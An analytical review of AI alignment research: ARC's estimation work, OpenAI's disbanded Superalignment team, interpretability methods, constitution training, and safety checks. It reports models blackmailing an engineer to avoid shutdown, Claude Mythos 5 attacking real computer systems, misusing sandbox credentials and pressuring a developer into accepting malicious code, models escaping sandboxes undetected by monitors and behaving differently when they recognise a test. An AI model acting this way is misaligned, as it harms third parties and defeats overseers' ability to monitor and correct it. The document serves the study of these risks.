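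That requires a precise account of what it means for a network to produce an output for a particular reason. ARC's candidate was the heuristic argument, which estimates how a system will behave by reasoning from its structure and assuming that its parts are unrelated unless someone has found a connection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Multiplying gives a chance of 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that chance by running the model would take roughly 10¹⁸ attempts, but estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million. If the conditions are linked, the estimate is wrong, and whoever finds the link adds it to the explanation.

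In 2025 ARC gave this programme a measurable target: to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, using the same amount of computation. This target is useful because researchers can tell when they have missed it. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that the target can be met for any kind of network, given a short enough explanation of the network's structure.

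ARC has reached its goal in a simple case. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports on basic layered networks with random parameters, which have not learned anything yet. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though they often took longer to run because they had not been optimised for the hardware. The algorithms rely on the parameters being random, and ARC says it is a long way from training frontier models this way. Results on small language models are worse. In a 2025 talk on *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that the best methods that ignored a model's internals beat those that used them, and the team moved to simpler networks. ARC has also published *AlgZoo*, a collection of models that remain unexplained even though they have fewer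 than 1,500 parameters, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3.

The original hope of detecting anomalous causes is even further off. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the idea is mostly "on the back burner". The estimation algorithms have reached level 2 as estimation methods, since they passed a controlled test, but not as alignment methods, because no test has involved a model that could deceive anyone.

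ELK remains unsolved after ARC's first attempts. Friedl et al. (2026) formally define the problem using diagrams of cause and effect, which is useful but doesn't solve it.

### Four years and a fifth of the computers

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set the goal of solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team, which would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured to date.

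OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on a vast scale. The team would train it with help from AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, search its behaviour and internals for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to check that the tests caught them. OpenAI's standard for success included convincing the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved. It called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success was not guaranteed.

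The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a *Fortune* report, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the work who said the team never got close to the promised share. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had defined the 20%, which might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

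The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. One said it had existed from the start. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever then stopped working with the team, so it lost its most influential advocate.

Kahn names a December 2023 paper by the team in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. This was a laboratory result at level 2, while the goal had been level 5. The team never tested whether its automated researcher would work.

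### Bad ideas or broken promises?

MIRI's 2017 project failed while the institute stayed intact. The project had money and leaders who believed in it, and those leaders gave it up. That is fairly good evidence against the idea, though weaker because Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried it out well. ARC also dropped its early strategies for reasons internal to the research. Superalignment is different, because OpenAI withdrew support before anyone could learn whether the plan was sound. Its collapse is almost no evidence about whether AI systems can do alignment research. Other groups have taken up the idea, including ARC, which is now hiring someone to automate as much of its work as possible.

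For a person deciding where to put effort, though, a programme that fails for institutional reasons has still failed, because a sound idea protects nobody if its researchers lose their computing power. Superalignment also depended on a company's voluntary commitment, which is the kind of commitment that people who prefer research distrust in governance. A few executives could end the programme that was supposed to produce results no parliament could repeal. On the policy side of the scale, the pledge reached roughly level 2, since OpenAI adopted it, but not level 3, because nobody could enforce it.

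The Superalignment programme cannot meet its four-year deadline of July 2027 because its team no longer exists. Defenders of research can still fairly argue that it is too early to say the problem proved unsolvable in four years.

A better answer is that ambitious research ought to fail often. Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, accepts this openly. *Returning to ARC* gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. The plan depends on every behaviour of a neural network having a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely, and on that explanation being not much harder to find than the network is to train, which Christiano thinks less likely than not. Success would greatly reduce takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AI systems permanently take control from humans. After accounting for the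 low chance of success and some smaller benefits, Christiano estimates that ARC's next few years might cut that risk from 20% to 19.6%, which would be a large reduction for one small organisation to achieve.

The record is also consistent with a low chance of success. If each of the three programmes had a 10% chance, all three would fail about 73% of the time (0.9³), compared with 12.5% if each had an even chance. There are only three cases, people remember them partly because they were so ambitious, and ARC's programme has not finished. Still, the results fit the view that alignment research is a worthwhile gamble better than the view that it is likely to work. A 10% chance could be the surer bet only if governance has a lower chance of an equally ambitious success, and that needs separate evidence.

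Backing many long shots works only if they are independent, because projects that share a mistaken assumption would all fail together. MIRI's commenter made this complaint about the small group who had tried to solve alignment from first principles. Christiano makes a similar complaint about the methods most researchers now work on, which might all stop working at the same point. ARC's bet is meant to guard against that. Christiano expects that if the bet is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

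## Has interpretability delivered what it promised?

ARC's search for explanations is part of interpretability, a field in which researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Like Superalignment, the field has a public target with a date.

### What the field set out to do

Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's lost source code from its machine code. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues proposed reverse-engineering language models in a similar way, an approach they called mechanistic interpretability. They hoped it would explain current safety problems and perhaps help researchers anticipate those of "powerful future models that have not yet been built" (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

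Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known version of the promise in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, with a high probability of finding tendencies to deceive or seek power, and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. He bet strongly that the field would get there within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

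Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, well before the scanner was ready. He therefore also called for controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies could use part of a one- or two-year lead to finish the research. His plan for a technical solution relied partly on government policy. Regulation also depended on the research, since Amodei thought it was too early to require such scans by law while nobody knew what the law should specify.

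### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, each layer of the network produces thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Researchers can read all of these numbers without knowing what any of them mean.

In early work on image models, researchers could sometimes match a single neuron, or unit of the network, to one concept. A "car detector", for example, responded when wheel detectors in an earlier layer were active. In language models, Anthropic's researchers found that most neurons responded to many unrelated words and ideas. They attributed this to superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

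A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), describe the usual method and one of its faults. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Call one of these lists *x*.
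2. An encoder converts *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of which can be negative.
3. Each feature has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as *x*. A decoder multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *x̂*.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible:

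loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

Minimising the squared distance between *x* and *x̂* keeps the features faithful to the model. The sum of the strengths is a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could copy *x* perfectly by using thousands of features at once, which would be no easier to read than the original. The penalty makes a few features account for each list of activations, which favours features that capture some recurring pattern.

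Researchers find out what a feature represents by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. An AI model can write the labels when there are too many for people to write. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". He estimated that even a small model might have a billion concepts, so this was a small fraction. Researchers can also turn a feature up. When they did this with one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

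The penalty also makes feature strengths too low. Suppose only one feature is active and its correct strength is 10. Training then minimises (10 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 10 − λ/2. If λ is 2, the feature gets a strength of 9. Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed the encoder to reduce this bias. A harder problem is that nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against, so a low loss does not show that the features are the right ones.

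### Attribution graphs

Features show which concepts are active in a model, but not how the model uses them. Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps between a question and its answer. Researchers build them with transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. This lets researchers connect features in earlier layers to features in later ones. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the model's output, and discard the weak connections. Then they suppress a feature in the real model to see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

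Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". Tracing this circuit is an advance on reading the answer alone, because it shows that the model went through an intermediate step. As of 2025, Anthropic had found only a small number of these circuits, mostly by hand, and expected there to be millions.

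The usefulness of a graph depends on how accurately its features are labelled. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that respond to the word "green" and are active when someone asks what colour grass is. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red". Suppressing the other has no effect, because it relates to the numerical codes for colours in software. The researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick from each group the feature that would change the answer. A perfect score was 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. Using the standard descriptions of the features, the model scored 0.446. Information about which later features each one connected to improved the score to 0.355. These cases were deliberately hard, but they show that a plausible label can be a poor guide to what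 a feature does.

### A test against a simpler method

In April 2024 the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. A year later Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the team tested whether the autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

The rival method was a linear probe. Researchers take a model's activations, which are lists of numbers, for many requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and learn one weight for each number. The weighted sum is the probe's score. Probes take little compute and require no theory of what the model is computing. Smith and colleagues expected that a probe using a few meaningful features from an autoencoder would do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns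 in the training data.

The experiment used a version of Google's Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. The probes were trained on 4,046 requests, some of them disguised with four kinds of jailbreak. The main test used 3,850 requests from other collections, with two jailbreaks that were absent from the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests to list synonyms for words in a dangerous question.

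Given one harmful and one harmless request from the unfamiliar set, the linear probe would score the harmful one higher about 999 times in 1,000. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features were enough to do well on familiar requests, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded some relevant information.

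The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of requests responded to question marks, and they realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Fixing this also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could spot similar faults. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe a pattern of promising results that disappeared once they compared them with a strong baseline.

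One task on one fairly small model cannot settle whether autoencoders work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had already listed faults in autoencoders that later designs might fix, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged that "harmful intent" might be too fuzzy to correspond to a few features. But they argued that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where it beats other methods, and they made autoencoder research a lower priority.

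### Auditing models before release

In December 2025 the same Google DeepMind team, led by Neel Nanda, went further. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from complete reverse-engineering, because progress had been disappointing and near-complete understanding still felt "far out of reach". It proposed that researchers instead pick a problem in current models that resembles one they expect in future models, and try the simplest method first. Nanda had already lowered the goal in an interview with Rob Wiblin that July. Picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still miss about a fifth, but according to Wiblin's summary it should help people muddle through if they also use other safeguards.

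Nanda's main example, which also opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%. The cause was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, which makes its test behaviour weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%.

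This is probably the field's best practical result so far, since without it Anthropic might have trusted a meaningless score. It gives less support to the ambitious programme, because sparse autoencoders did not beat the best method for finding the direction, which was to compare the activations from just two contrasting prompts. The 8% is also uncertain, because interfering with a model's activations can itself cause bad behaviour, and the team only partly removed the awareness.

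Anthropic has since built a tool that translates activations into ordinary language, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information. The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked the findings with other methods.

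They used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It helped them identify faulty training data as the cause of the model's habit of suddenly replying in Russian. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers, the tool also found signs that the model recognized it was being tested in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned a test. The rate in ordinary use was 4%, so the weakest of these signals were barely above the baseline. But the signals changed as expected when researchers made the tests more realistic.

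In another kind of exercise, researchers give a model a hidden fault and ask others to find it. Amodei reported that several teams had succeeded, some with interpretability tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents did better at this with the researchers' tool than without it, even when the agents could not see the data that had caused the fault.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

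On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team's main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Over the previous year, it had moved much of its effort to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

The team's priorities include monitoring a model's activations for misaligned thinking that the model does not write down. Lindsey argues that this is now more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another priority is finding the causes of incidents, such as those in which models attacked real computer systems and tried to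 cover up forbidden actions. The team also wants to predict how training will change a model, partly because alignment training often generalises poorly.

Complete understanding is therefore no longer the main goal, though basic science continues. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. But the new agenda calls for tools that can answer particular questions soon, without a complete account of the network.

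### Has it met the target?

Anthropic has less than four weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year begins, or about 13 months if it means by the end of the year. So far nobody has shown that interpretability can reliably detect most model problems. Showing this would require knowing how many problems a model has, which researchers know only for models in which they planted the problems themselves. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines a misaligned computation as one that a reasonable person with full understanding would object to, and adds that this understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

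Tools for auditing models have reached level 3 on the success scale, because a frontier developer has used them on models it was about to release, but they have not clearly reached level 4. For Sonnet 4.5, interpretability corrected a test score, which is useful only if somebody acts on the correction. Tracing the Russian replies to bad data was closer to a direct improvement, but the fault was not especially dangerous. Barez (2026) argues more broadly in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that interpretability methods rarely connect understanding to action.

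The original programme has done less well. Suppressing a feature sometimes changes an answer as researchers predict, which meets level 2, but only for small pieces of a model. No one has fully explained a frontier model, or even all of the tiny networks that ARC published.

### Were the narrower goals a mistake?

Google DeepMind's researchers would deny that their change of direction was a failure. They tested a method, found that it did worse than a simpler one and put less effort into it, which is what good researchers should do. They regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. The Sonnet 4.5 result also supports them, since Lindsey's team found that the model's score was wrong without needing to understand the model deeply.

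This is a good defence of the researchers' judgement, but full understanding, the original goal, was supposed to reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for, including in models that hide them. The new goal does not provide this. Lindsey's team could subtract evaluation awareness because they already suspected it. Natural language autoencoders may recover some of the ability to find unsuspected problems, and Google DeepMind still rates sparse autoencoders highly for discovering the unexpected. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the pragmatic approach, adds that the researchers have not explained how they would notice when success on a present-day problem no longer indicates progress on the future one.

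The comparison with governance also requires judging both fields by the same standard. If campaigners for a global pause settled for compulsory incident reports, they might have shown excellent judgement, but they would not have achieved a pause. Similarly, interpretability now looks a surer bet than it did in 2021 mainly because researchers have replaced a level 5 goal with several less ambitious ones at levels 3 and 4.

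The field may also have given up too early. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that superposition was largely a misreading of the evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, about 90% of these sides had one main job, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though in an older model and with weaker tools. The Information reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

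Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques would work on their unpublished designs. If they do work, full understanding is more achievable than Google DeepMind and Anthropic now assume. Researchers would still have to use what each neuron responds to to explain why a model did something, and the two "green" features show how easily that step can go wrong.

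## How well do today's training methods and safety checks work?

The best evidence for technical work comes from changing how models behave, which developers can do without being able to explain a model's internal computations. Their training methods measurably improve the models they sell, and their checks catch some of the misbehaviour that remains. Anthropic has published much of the detail and has an interest in the result, so outside testers' findings matter.

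### Training on a constitution

RLHF shows a model which answers people prefer. Constitution-based training begins with a written account of how a model should behave and why. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude’s Constitution*, set out Anthropic's intentions for the values and behaviour of its Claude models. Character training is a broader name for teaching a model a consistent set of values and traits, in the hope that it will act on them in situations its developers never considered. At Anthropic the process goes roughly like this:

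1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Some of it is science fiction about AI systems that turn on people.
2. Another model writes documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that live up to it. The new model trains on these as if they were more ordinary text.
3. The new model learns to imitate example conversations in which an assistant follows the constitution and gives its reasons.
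4. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. For some tasks an AI judge gives the score instead of a person.

### What *Teaching Claude Why* found

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments on agentic misalignment, in which AI agents faced fictional dilemmas. Models from several companies sometimes did something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude did this and what would stop it.

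They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations with no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. In an unfamiliar role, Claude fell back on pretraining and continued the scenario as if it were a dramatic story about an AI. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

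Kutasov and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved on average across three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An assistant behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the assistant also reasons about the ethics | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
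| More of the same | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed an assistant refusing a temptation much like those in the test, yet the training barely helped. Adding the reasons for refusing helped far more, although the assistant acted equally well in both sets. The conversations in the last row worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas with 28 times as much text. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice in them to fit the constitution more closely, and without that rewriting the rate was 19%.

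Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit of a much wider range of behaviour. Training on advice reduced misbehaviour in the audit, but training on dilemmas like those in the test did not, probably because a model can learn the right response to one kind of dilemma without learning anything that applies elsewhere. Such training can even do harm, because it removes the warning sign while leaving most of the fault in place.

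Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, on dilemmas similar to those used in testing, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with newer methods.

The documents and stories about good AI systems also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in models that had otherwise received only light, generic training. None of the stories was about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

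This is strong evidence by the standards of the field. Kutasov and colleagues compared versions of the same model, so greater capability cannot explain the gains, as it can for many safety benchmarks. Anthropic has used the methods in every production model since Opus 4.5, which puts the methods at level 3 on the success scale. But most of the experiments used Anthropic's smaller models. Kutasov and colleagues also do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

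Seven months later Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. In the December 2026 update where it complained of poor generalisation, the team also reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because the effects of some of the training sets that Kutasov and colleagues tried carried over to new situations and others did not. Nobody has a reliable way to predict which will carry over, so developers have to test, and their confidence in the training depends on how good the tests are.

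### Sandboxes and real systems

In November 2026, the security news site Help Net Security reported on tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach). Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

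Mythos 5.2 is more capable than Mythos 5, so lack of ability does not explain this large improvement. But Anthropic regards Mythos 5 as an outlier that did badly on several related tests, so part of the drop may be a return to normal. The last two figures are too close to show further progress.

Mythos 5 was also one of four Claude models that attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. All four had been told they had no internet access, but the people running the exercises had left the connection open by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming it was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model broke into outside systems but stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

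In July 2026 Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models often called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through an incident, after editing the record to make clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to judge it real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and was reckless about harm.

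These failures were serious but limited. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden what they did, worked together or pursued any goal except the exercise. It searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe. Its released models also have safeguards that it had switched off for these exercises.

Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which is the most damaging finding for the case that today's methods work. The company had never run a test with a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

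The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 test runs. AISI (2026) reported that in the worst case the model tried to pressure a real software developer into accepting malicious code, though no harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often attacked even when, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but weaker results.

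### Better behaviour or better test-taking?

Anthropic also built simulations based on the incidents and tested newer models in them. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found some evidence that extra alignment training had helped. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

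XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on the AISI incident, describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being tested.

Evaluation awareness is hard to correct for because it can distort a score in either direction. Lindsey's team found that Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, so its score was too good. A model that mistakes a real situation for an exercise may behave worse than it otherwise would, as Mythos 5 perhaps did. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

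A model's overall rate of misbehaviour in safety tests can differ greatly from its rate in the tests it doesn't recognise as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of all tests and recognises 90% of them as tests. Its rate in the remaining 10% could be anywhere from zero, if it misbehaves only in tests it recognises, to 30%, if it misbehaves only in tests it doesn't.

The problem seems to be growing. In AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic used a stricter criterion, looking for signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

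cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, either in direction or in size. The complaint is fair, since the company's researchers estimated such an effect for Sonnet 4.5. Without an equivalent for Mythos 5.2, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the low sandbox figure would survive in real use.

### Reading a model's reasoning

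A developer that cannot fully trust its tests can still monitor the model as it works, often by having another AI model read its actions, its written reasoning or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor mainly because language models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several leading companies and AISI, described readable reasoning as a unique opportunity for safety but warned that it was fragile.

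AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures from three of the institute's experiments:

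- **Reasoning without writing.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems worth about 6 minutes.
- **Control over what the reasoning shows.** Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out particular content when researchers told them to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, and the experiment does not show how often models do it without instructions.
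- **Getting past a monitor.** Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

AISI got the last figure by testing a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards and excluding the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. With refusals included, about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

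This result does not conflict with Anthropic's 3.1%, because Anthropic measured how often the model went outside a sandbox during its tests, while AISI measured how often it escaped undetected when told to try. Training seems to have made Mythos 5.2 less inclined to misbehave than Mythos 5, but a monitor would be less likely to notice if it did misbehave.

The trend may be hard to reverse. The OpenAI paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that continues, each stronger model will give monitors less to read, even if its developer never trains against the written reasoning.

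*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several other ways to lose the evidence, including accidentally grading the reasoning along with the answer, and adds one of its own, rewards that do not match what the developer wants. Readable reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested a new monitor of this type on past incidents, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real, though it caught the others. Anthropic still had a working defence, because its monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this sort of behaviour, but AISI judges that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

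### METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk that misalignment in its models would cause catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous risk report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain much of the harm that remained.

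METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section of the assessment in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of their alignment training or the safeguards around them. It called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

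Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If METR is right, alignment research is only partly responsible for the present level of safety. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe would be fairly safe even with mediocre training, but that protection shrinks with every more capable release. METR's review is therefore a reason to want much more alignment research, because training and safeguards will have to provide the protection that limited capability provides now.

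Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to take control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game the benchmarks.

### Catching misalignment and correcting it

Anthropic's essay *Putting up Bumpers* sets out a plan for aligning models without knowing in advance whether a training method will work, since nobody is likely to understand alignment well enough in time. It compares developers to a child bowling with bumpers in the gutters, whose badly aimed ball can still reach the pins. The developer would train a model as well as it can, then audit it in many ways. If a check found a warning sign, the developer would look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. It would keep monitoring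 the model after release.

The plan assumes that at least one of about half a dozen fairly independent checks would catch any dangerous misalignment in an early human-level system, and that a reasonably small number of attempts would produce a well-aligned model.

The essay acknowledges that retraining until a model passes the checks raises the risk of releasing a misaligned one. Suppose a developer's training keeps producing misaligned models, and each has a 5% chance of passing every check. After ten attempts, there is about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one has passed, and the developer would release that model. More checks, and more varied ones, reduce this risk.

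The Mythos 5 incidents partly tested the plan. The checks before release failed. Anthropic then found the incidents, investigated them, added tests and changed its training, and its later models did much better in the simulations. This is roughly the cycle the essay describes. But Anthropic discovered the problem only after models had broken into real systems, and it never found a single root cause. The checks also weren't fully independent, because the same habit of reasoning that led the model to carry on also misled the monitor that read its reasoning. Evaluation awareness could likewise weaken every behavioural test at once.

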